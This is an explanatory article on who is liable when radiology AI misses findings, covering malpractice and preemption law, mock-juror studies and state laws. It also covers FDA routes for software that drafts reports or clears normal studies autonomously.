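Suppose a hospital uses the second reader for lung nodules, and a 58-year-old man has a chest X-ray there before knee surgery. A 12-millimetre nodule is partly hidden behind a rib, and the radiologist reports that his lungs are clear. Fourteen months later he has lung cancer that has spread. He can sue the radiologist, the hospital, the software's manufacturer or all three. He would sue mainly under state law, because the federal device statute gives injured patients no right to sue a manufacturer for damages.

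A missed nodule is malpractice only if the man can show that the radiologist fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done with the same X-ray, and that this harmed him. If the cancer was already incurable when the X-ray was taken, he may lose even if she was careless. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, but many radiologists work for separate practices. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example in how it sets up the software. If the man sued the manufacturer, he would argue that the product's design or warnings were defective.

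In such a case the label is only evidence. Lawyers can use it to argue about what a careful user would have done, whether the manufacturer gave enough warning, or whether someone misused the product.

### What protects the manufacturer

Most states apply the *learned intermediary doctrine* to prescription drugs and devices. Under this doctrine, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the clinician, who then weighs the risk for the patient. If the company adequately warned the radiologist that its software misses nodules behind ribs, a patient can't claim that it should have warned him too. If the manual omitted a weakness the company knew about, the doctrine doesn't protect the company, but the patient still has to show that a proper warning would have changed what the radiologist did.

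The doctrine suits a doctor choosing a drug for one patient better than it suits imaging software. A hospital committee buys the software, it runs on every eligible X-ray, and the radiologist may never have read the manual. A court would have to decide whether warning the hospital was enough.

Federal law can also block a claim entirely, which lawyers call *preemption*. The 1976 device amendments bar states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. How much this protects a manufacturer depends on how its product reached the market.

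In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a pacemaker lead that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) process in 1982 and that apparently failed in a patient eight years later. Medtronic argued that the FDA's finding of substantial equivalence was a federal design requirement, so a Florida jury could not demand a different design. The Court disagreed, because the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had allowed Medtronic to sell the lead but had not required any particular design. The Court also held that states may award damages for breaking state duties that parallel federal ones.

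The Court reached a different result in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), which concerned a PMA-approved balloon catheter that burst in a patient's coronary artery. The FDA had reviewed the safety of that particular catheter and required Medtronic to make it with almost no deviation from the approved design. A verdict that New York law required a safer catheter would have added to the federal requirements, so the Court barred the claims. It left open claims that a manufacturer had violated the federal requirements.

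The FDA clears almost all imaging AI through the 510(k) process, so patients can generally bring design and warning claims against the manufacturers. The first mammography CAD products had premarket approval (PMA), which probably gave their manufacturers much stronger protection from such claims. The FDA's 2020 reclassification therefore probably exposed later manufacturers to more lawsuits.

A manufacturer might try to distinguish its product from the pacemaker lead, which had to meet only general controls. CADe software must meet special controls, and the manufacturer could argue that these are specific federal requirements that a state may not add to. This argument would be strongest if the FDA had dictated the wording of a warning. The CADe rule requires manufacturers to warn of situations in which the device may fail, but leaves them to identify those situations. A claim that the manufacturer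 hid a known weakness would therefore largely parallel the federal rule.

### The radiologist dismissed a correct mark

If the software marked the nodule and the radiologist dismissed the mark, the patient's strongest claim is against her, because she looked at the right place and misjudged it. The label doesn't require her to accept every mark, but it leaves the decision to her, so it doesn't excuse her mistake. The hospital may have to pay if it employs her. The claim against the manufacturer is weak because its product found the nodule.

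The radiologist's best defence is that most of the software's marks are false. Suppose 1% of the 28,000 X-rays the hospital analyses each year show a nodule, and the software performs as it did in the local test, correctly marking 84% of those X-rays and falsely marking 15% of the others. It would produce about 235 correct marks and 4,160 false ones. About 95% of the marks would be false, so a competent radiologist would have to dismiss nearly all of them.

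*Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that it is difficult to persuade jurors to excuse a radiologist for missing something they can see themselves. If CADe software circled a missed nodule before the radiologist signed her report, the plaintiff's lawyer can show the jurors that too.

### The software missed the nodule too

Suppose instead that the software did not mark the nodule, and the radiologist took this as reassurance. If she skipped part of her own search, the label is evidence against her, because it requires a full reading without the software first. If she searched properly but overlooked the nodule, she was no more careless than she would have been without the software.

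The man could sue the manufacturer, but one missed nodule doesn't prove a defect. Software with a sensitivity of 84% misses about one nodule in six, and the label may have disclosed this. He would have a stronger case if he showed that the company overstated the software's sensitivity or could have built a safer product at reasonable cost. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that AI's opacity makes it hard to establish what caused an error. His experts would at least want to run the same version of the software on the old X-ray, which may be impossible if the vendor has since replaced that version.

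A plaintiff who proves the software was defective might still lose, because he also has to show that a mark from the software would have changed the radiologist's report. The radiologist could truthfully testify that she dismisses most marks.

### The hospital used the software outside its label

The man's X-ray might have come from a portable machine that was not on the compatibility list. Using the software on that image may have been lawful but could still have been careless. His lawyer could use the list to argue that the hospital knew, or should have known, that nobody had shown the software to work on such images. The hospital could reply with its own test results, if it had any.

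The hospital would be easier to blame than the radiologist, because it controls the routing rules and the radiologist may not have known which machine took the X-ray. The manufacturer would argue misuse, but that defence would be weaker if its engineers had connected the portable machines or a salesperson had said they would work, because the company could then hardly claim that it didn't expect them to be used.

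The doctor in *Riegel* also used the catheter off-label. Its label advised against use in heavily calcified arteries and set a pressure limit of eight atmospheres, but he used it in such an artery and inflated it to ten. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether he was negligent. A manufacturer without the protection of a PMA would probably make such facts central to its defence.

### The hospital set the software up wrongly

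In another version of the case, the software marks the nodule, but a viewer upgrade has stopped the marked images from appearing. The radiologist sees no marks and assumes the software made none. The man now has a good claim against the hospital for failing to check its system after the upgrade. The installation instructions would be useful evidence, particularly if one of the steps for the hospital was to send a test image.

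The radiologist still had to read the X-ray properly, and a jury might ask why she didn't notice that marks had stopped appearing. The manufacturer could share the blame if its software didn't warn that the results hadn't arrived, or if its own staff had set up the display.

The contract between a hospital and its vendor may determine who eventually pays. Under an *indemnification clause*, one party agrees to cover the other's losses, so the hospital could end up paying for a lawsuit against the vendor. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, targets such vendor clauses in its framework for AI liability, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

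### How mock jurors judge a dismissed mark

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist who works in radiology research at Brown University, and colleagues tested whether AI changes how people judge a radiologist's mistake. Their 2025 study in *NEJM AI* had 1,334 participants, all U.S. adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. They acted as jurors in imaginary lawsuits. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned how often it was wrong.

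*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the radiologist missed an abnormality the AI had flagged, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had also missed the abnormality. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warned that missing something the AI correctly found could be legally worse for radiologists than missing it without any AI.

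Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. In the imaginary hospital, the useful error rate would be the share of marks that are false, which is 95%. The label can't include this figure because it depends on how many of the hospital's patients have nodules. A hospital that counts its false marks is therefore collecting evidence that its radiologists could use in their defence.

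In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% if she read it first without the AI and then again with it, as she would with a second reader. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

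Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, says in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such results can help hospitals decide which workflow to require or whether to settle a case. But the radiologist made the same mistake either way, so the second reading protected her without helping the patient. In the experiment with dog X-rays, participants who answered before seeing the AI's output hardly ever changed their answers. A hospital could therefore adopt the second-reader order for legal protection and find that its radiologists dismiss more of the AI's correct marks.

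These studies are better evidence of what sways jurors than of how often radiologists would lose at trial, because participants read a short description of a case instead of hearing opposing experts and deliberating with eleven other jurors.

Experiments on treatment advice suggest something similar. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and the patient came to harm. Doctors faced less blame if they accepted advice to provide standard care than if they rejected it. Rejecting advice to depart from standard care did not reduce blame in the same way.

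Radiologists may respond by ordering more tests. If the imaginary hospital's radiologists ordered a CT scan for one in ten of the false marks, about 416 patients a year would have an unnecessary scan. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which adds to costs and makes patients anxious.

### What the courts have decided

There are few legal precedents on AI in radiology, according to experts cited by Bettelheim. New imaging technology has often taken years to reach the courts. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts Berlin's finding that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. But mammography CAD has been on sale since 1998, so novelty doesn't fully explain the lack of precedents. A patient who can show jurors a visible tumour may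 not need to bring an expensive claim about the software.

In 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court decided a related case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, although it did not involve AI that reads images. HeartWise's software took measurements from heart ultrasounds and other tests and classified the results as normal or abnormal. Joshua Sampson, who was 29, had the tests at a licensed clinic because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The report listed his ultrasound measurements as normal. A nurse practitioner went over it with him, and less than three weeks later he died of a congenital heart condition.

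His widow's negligence claim against HeartWise failed. She had alleged mistakes in interpretation and diagnosis, but those tasks belonged to the clinic's doctors, and the licensing agreement left final decisions about patients to the clinic. The court did consider HeartWise responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's protocols, but she had not alleged errors in either.

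The court also revived Sampson's fraud claim against HeartWise, because a jury could conclude that the company's website had helped persuade her to have the tests. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, says the company escaped liability because of the licensing agreement and omits the fraud claim, which makes the decision look safer for vendors than it was. An "assistive" label might similarly help an imaging company defend against a misdiagnosis claim, but it would be much less useful if the company had advertised its software as a "Virtual Resident", as RADLogics did.

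### Recent state laws

Two recent state laws make it harder to blame the software alone. Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence and review the records it creates. They must also tell patients that they use it. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that someone else was at fault, so the California law would not settle how the radiologist, hospital and manufacturer should divide the damages for the missed nodule.

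Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products they used as intended injure patients. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product.

### Whether clinicians should carry the risk

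The case for such protection is that a company can sell software whose workings the radiologist can't inspect, then use the label to leave her responsible for the result. She has not seen the training data, may not have chosen the alert threshold, and often can't tell a false mark from a correct one. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, whom Bettelheim quotes, found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argue that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume that the operator controls the technology.

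The argument for holding the radiologist liable is that she can compare the X-ray with earlier ones, read the patient's history and phone the doctor who ordered it, while the nodule software has only the image. She would also owe the patient a careful reading even without the software. If the law excused her whenever the software was wrong, she would have less reason to search carefully, even though the FDA accepts modest evidence for these products partly because a clinician still makes the diagnosis.

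This reply is convincing when the nodule was visible on an X-ray that the radiologist had time to read. It is much weaker when the vendor overstated the software's accuracy or the hospital's viewer hid the marks, because reading the X-ray more carefully would not have revealed either problem. It is also weaker if the hospital uses the software to justify a heavier workload. A radiologist who has to read 80 X-rays an hour instead of 60 has 45 seconds for each instead of a minute, and the hospital should share responsibility for what she misses.

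## Software that drafts reports or reads alone

Radiologists carry much of the legal risk of imaging AI because they still have to read every study. Several companies want their software to write the first draft of the report, or to report some studies as normal without a radiologist opening them.

### Why greater accuracy is not enough

Even if a company's CADe software marked every nodule on a chest X-ray and nothing else, the company could not sell it as a replacement for a radiologist. The CADe definition rules that out. The FDA also requires evidence that clinicians read better with the software, which a company could not provide for software that works without a clinician.

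The other CAD types don't cover software that drafts full reports or reads alone. CADt software can't take a study out of the reading queue, and CADx software leaves the diagnosis to the clinician. CADe/x comes closest to drafting a report, because it can identify what a finding is and where. But a full report also covers what is absent, compares the images with earlier ones and often recommends a next step, and none of these is in the CADe/x definition. A company could still argue that the sentence "small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung" gives the same information as a labelled outline.

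A company that wants its second-reader software to draft reports or read scans alone needs a new intended use and evidence to support it. Changing the underlying model, even radically, does not change the intended use.

### A foundation model with a CADe label

In September 2026, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, an established type of product that uses a new type of model. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that the company describes it as one of the first cleared chest X-ray products built on a foundation model. The model learned general visual patterns from a large volume of chest X-rays, whereas an older detection program typically learned only the finding it was built to detect.

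The clearance covers four categories: nodules, consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces), abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and abnormalities around the lungs such as pneumothorax. According to Imaging Technology News, the same model is already part of DeepHealth's European product, which analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

DeepHealth says the model will speed up development of software that detects new findings, but it won't necessarily speed up FDA review. If the company trains the model to detect rib fractures, for example, it will probably need another 510(k), especially now that the FDA has refused to exempt experienced makers from filing them.

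When the same model detects both nodules and pneumothorax, an update meant to find more nodules could make the software worse at finding pneumothorax, so the company has to retest everything. Separate programs can be retrained without affecting each other. A hospital that installs a new X-ray machine should likewise check all four categories of a shared model, because one change in image quality could affect them all.

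### What a Breakthrough designation means

Aidoc, an imaging AI company, wants to draft radiology reports with its foundation model, CARE. The FDA gave Aidoc's First Read software a Breakthrough Device designation in June 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The software would analyse chest X-rays and generate preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026).

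Harrison.ai announced a similar designation in November in its press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Its software would use the current image, relevant earlier images and reports, and the patient's history.

The FDA gives this designation to devices that could offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The company gets more contact with reviewers during development and priority review when it submits the device. The device still has to meet the usual standard for clearance, De Novo classification or approval, and the company can't sell it until the FDA authorizes it. Harrison.ai says its drafting software is for investigational use only.

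Breakthrough designation also does not reliably predict whether a product will reach the market. Harrison.ai says that only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorisation, although it has obtained clearance for two of its own four designated devices. The 16% probably understates the eventual success rate, since some of the other devices are still in development. But the phrase "FDA Breakthrough" in a brochure does not mean that the FDA has found the product safe and effective.

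### When the radiologist starts from a draft

A draft report on the screen when the study opens changes the reading order more than a concurrent mark does, because the radiologist starts from a complete answer and decides what to change. With a mark, she still has to decide what to write.

A draft report might read "Lungs clear. No pneumothorax" when the X-ray shows a pneumothorax, visible as a thin rim of air above the right lung. A CADe product that missed it would leave the area unmarked. The draft instead includes a false statement that there is no pneumothorax, worded as confidently as the correct sentences around it, and the radiologist adopts that statement as her own if she signs the report.

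Requiring a radiologist to approve each report may not be much of a safeguard. *FDA Defines Radiological Computer Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (ODT, 2018), written when the FDA created the CADe/x type, called it an open question whether "always use your professional judgment" had any real-world meaning. That question is harder for a drafted report, because accepting a draft takes less work than correcting it.

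Harrison.ai's early results are promising but don't settle whether drafts help radiologists find more abnormalities. In an internal test covering 14 findings that need action, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. But drafts can also omit abnormalities that the radiologist would have found. Suppose that among 1,000 abnormalities, a radiologist alone finds 900 and misses 100. The draft mentions 63 of those 100, and she accepts half of them, so she gains about 32. If the draft also omits 10% of the 900, and this leads her to overlook half of those omitted, she loses 45 and finds fewer abnormalities than she would have alone. If additions and omissions sway her equally, she finds more with the draft only if it omits fewer than 7% of the abnormalities she would have found alone (63 of 900).

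The time savings are ambiguous too. In a pilot reader study, the draft cut reporting time by 49% (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). If a radiologist spends 70 seconds looking at an X-ray and 50 seconds dictating, eliminating the dictation would save her only 42% of that time, so a 49% saving would mean that she also spent less time looking. That might be harmless if the draft helped her find things faster, or it might mean that she checked less.

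A company could avoid much of this problem by asking the radiologist to dictate her own report first and then comparing it with the software's version. The software would then work much like a second reader, but the radiologist would lose most of the time savings that make drafting attractive.

### Why reading an image rules out the exemption

Some drafting tools never look at the image, and the FDA treats these very differently. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

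1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain other signals and patterns, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

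Software that reads scans fails the first criterion, so it doesn't qualify even if it meets the other three. Congress based that criterion on the software's input, so how easily the user can check the output doesn't affect it. In its current guidance, the FDA (2026) counts enhancing an image, measuring something on it or locating a suspected nodule as processing or analysis, and it names CADe and CADx among its examples.

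The FDA's 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, changed how the agency treats tools that work only from a radiologist's words. For example, a radiologist might dictate "8-millimetre solid nodule in the right upper lobe", and a language model might add a summary and the follow-up that clinical guidelines recommend. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute says in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the FDA would have regulated such a tool under its 2022 guidance because it makes a specific diagnostic recommendation. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for this kind of software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the software meets the other criteria, and a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text.

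This policy is called *enforcement discretion*, and it is weaker than an exemption. The tool is still legally a device because it gives a specific recommendation, which fails the third criterion, and the FDA could change its policy without a new law. The tool falls outside the policy if it offers only one follow-up plan for the nodule when guidelines allow two reasonable ones. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) stresses that the policy also doesn't cover the tool if the tool itself measures the nodule on the CT.

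The FDA also regulates some software because it informs urgent decisions. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) give the example of software that uses a radiologist's written findings, not the scan itself, to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. They explain in their slides that automation bias increases when the user has no time to consider other information.

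These rules can be hard to apply to a product like HOPPR Presto, which went on sale in June 2026. It puts findings from AI models chosen by the practice into the radiologist's own report template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). The findings therefore come from other software, not from a radiologist as in the FDA's example. The guidance does generally accept results from other devices as medical information, but only when the user follows those devices' labelling.

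A hospital could break that condition without realizing it. If a triage product sends an alert for pneumothorax and the drafting tool turns it into "pneumothorax present", the hospital is using a triage flag as a diagnosis. If the tool puts a second reader's marks into a draft that the radiologist sees before reading the images, it breaks the reading protocol. A hospital should check the label of every model that feeds such a tool, as well as the legal status of the tool itself.

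### Two products that read alone in Europe

European regulation already allows some software to report normal studies without a radiologist. The Lithuanian company Oxipit received a CE mark for its ChestLink software in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. The mark allows ChestLink to be sold in the European Union. According to its Beudamed entry, ChestLink generates the report without a radiologist if it classifies a chest X-ray with confidence as having no findings that need action.

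ChestLink does not write final reports on abnormal X-rays. One reason, according to Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?*, is that two radiologists may describe the same shadow quite differently, which makes a correct report harder to define.

In a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays from primary care, ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, and missed no critical findings, according to a press release from Oxipit (2022). If 2,000 of 10,000 X-rays were abnormal, ChestLink would wrongly clear about four of them and correctly clear about 2,900 of the 8,000 normal ones. Radiologists would have 29% fewer X-rays to read, and about one in 730 automatic reports would be wrong. The specificity is low by design, because the software sends anything doubtful to a person. The Swedish company Sectra acquired Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*,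 and ChestLink still has its European certification.

Vara obtained a similar certification for breast screening on 2 September 2026. Its software can issue a normal report for any mammogram it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads every other examination, according to a press release from Vara (2026). The company calls it the first breast AI certified anywhere to do this. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software* reports that Vara had a CE certificate for an independent second reader a year earlier.

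Vara attributes the new certification largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. ATMON tracks each site's settings, mammography machines, recall rate and cancer detection rate, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if these move outside set limits. The company does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reading immediately, because some guidelines don't yet permit it.

Radiologists read every mammogram in the PRAIM study, so its good results don't show how many cancers a programme would miss if nobody read the ones the AI tagged as normal. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) nonetheless presents the study as part of the path to certification.

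### Whether the FDA has authorised anything similar

The FDA does not appear to have authorised any radiology software to issue a report that no clinician checks, but it has authorised such software outside radiology. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and the FDA granted its De Novo request in 2018. IntuitionLabs describes it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system.

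In breast imaging, Clairity's software comes closest to reading alone in one respect, because it works separately from the radiologist. It analyses a screening mammogram and estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years, according to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*. But the FDA's De Novo decision of May 2025 does not cover detecting cancer or guiding interpretation, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, so a radiologist still has to read the mammogram.

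### The likely routes in the United States

A company that wanted to sell autonomous reading software in the US would probably be unable to use a 510(k), because it would need a radiology predicate with the same intended use. It would have to use De Novo or PMA instead.

De Novo would suit such software if special controls could make the risk acceptable. The FDA might limit the software to clearly normal studies from tested machines, and require monitoring like Vara's. It wrote new controls for triage software, then a new function, after Viz.ai's De Novo request (FDA, 2020). If the agency decided such controls were not enough, the software would stay in Class III and need a PMA, as mammography CAD once did.

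One drawback of a PMA is that, under *Riegel*, it would probably protect the manufacturer from many state-law claims. With autonomous reading, the patient would have no reading radiologist to sue either.

The table shows the likely routes. DeepHealth has already used the first, but the others are predictions. The FDA could take a different view of a particular product.

| Software | What the radiologist does | Likely route | Main evidence |
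|---|---|---|---|
| CADe built on a foundation model | Reads the study | 510(k) | Performance for each category of finding, often with a reader study |
| Summary of a radiologist's findings | Reads the study, then edits the summary | No FDA review while the enforcement policy applies | None that the FDA reviews in advance |
| Report drafted from the image | Checks and signs the draft | De Novo, or perhaps 510(k) for a narrow draft | Reader study of finished reports |
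| Autonomous reports on normal studies | Nothing for the studies it clears | De Novo or PMA | Prospective study with follow-up of cleared patients |

A reader study of drafting software should compare the final signed reports, because a radiologist can make a good draft worse. It should also include enough wrong drafts to show how often radiologists correct them. Besides an unaided group, the study should have a group whose software only marks possible findings on the images as they read, because those marks might give much of the same benefit with less influence on the report's wording.

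Standalone accuracy matters much more for autonomous software, because nobody corrects the result. A normal mammogram is also difficult to verify, so researchers would have to follow the women screened for a year or more to see whether cancer appeared.

Even a large study leaves uncertainty. At a prevalence of 0.5%, 100,000 mammograms would include about 500 cancers. If the software cleared none of those cancers as normal, the true share it clears could still be as high as about 0.6% (a statistical rule of thumb, three divided by the number of cases). Vara's software handles roughly three million screenings a year in Germany, which at the same prevalence would include 15,000 cancers. An autonomous reader might clear up to 90 of them. The study would also have to estimate how many of those cancers radiologists would have missed anyway.

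For software to read mammograms alone, the FDA would have to authorise it, and the federal rule that a qualified physician must interpret each mammogram would have to change.

### The case for letting software clear normal studies

The best argument for autonomous reading is that radiologists who screen for breast cancer spend most of their time on women who don't have it. Vara says around 97% of mammograms are normal. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer, and the software clears 6,000 mammograms, including one with cancer. An American clinic would save 6,000 readings, and a European programme with double reading would save 12,000. About one in 82 of the remaining 4,000 women would have cancer, instead of one in 200, so the radiologist might find it easier to stay alert.

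If radiologists would have recalled 2% of the 6,000, 120 women would avoid further tests, which would directly benefit those who are healthy. The one missed cancer is a real harm, but a radiologist might have missed it too.

An autonomous label can also describe how software is used more honestly than an assistive one. If a busy radiologist barely glances at the studies her software leaves unmarked, she is already relying on it to decide many cases, though no one has tested it for that use. To get an autonomous label, the manufacturer would have to prove that the software can read those studies alone.

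### The case against

The American College of Radiology and RSNA urged the FDA in 2020 not to allow autonomous AI in radiology yet. In a letter described in AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they wrote that such software should be as safe as the physicians it replaces, including in using context and noticing secondary findings, and that this level of safety was "a long way off". AI has improved greatly since then, so that forecast deserves little weight now, but the requirement is still sensible. A chest X-ray with no sign of the suspected pneumonia may show an unexpected bone tumour, and software that never learned to recognise bone tumours should not report that X-ray as normal.

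Mistakes could also be more uniform. Radiologists differ in what they overlook, so a second reader, or a different radiologist reading a later exam, may catch an error. A model that misses a particular kind of subtle cancer may miss it at every hospital that uses the model, and again at the same woman's next screening.

The most serious problem is detecting missed cancers. Monitoring can quickly detect a new machine or a sudden jump in the share of mammograms cleared, but a missed cancer goes unnoticed until the woman has symptoms or returns for screening. Checking a sample doesn't help a single clinic much. In the example above, a radiologist who reviewed a random 600 of the 6,000 cleared mammograms each year would find a missed cancer about once a decade, assuming she could see it. A national programme could pool such checks across many sites and track cancers that appear between screening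 rounds. This would be much harder for American clinics, because a woman whose cancer they missed may be diagnosed somewhere else.
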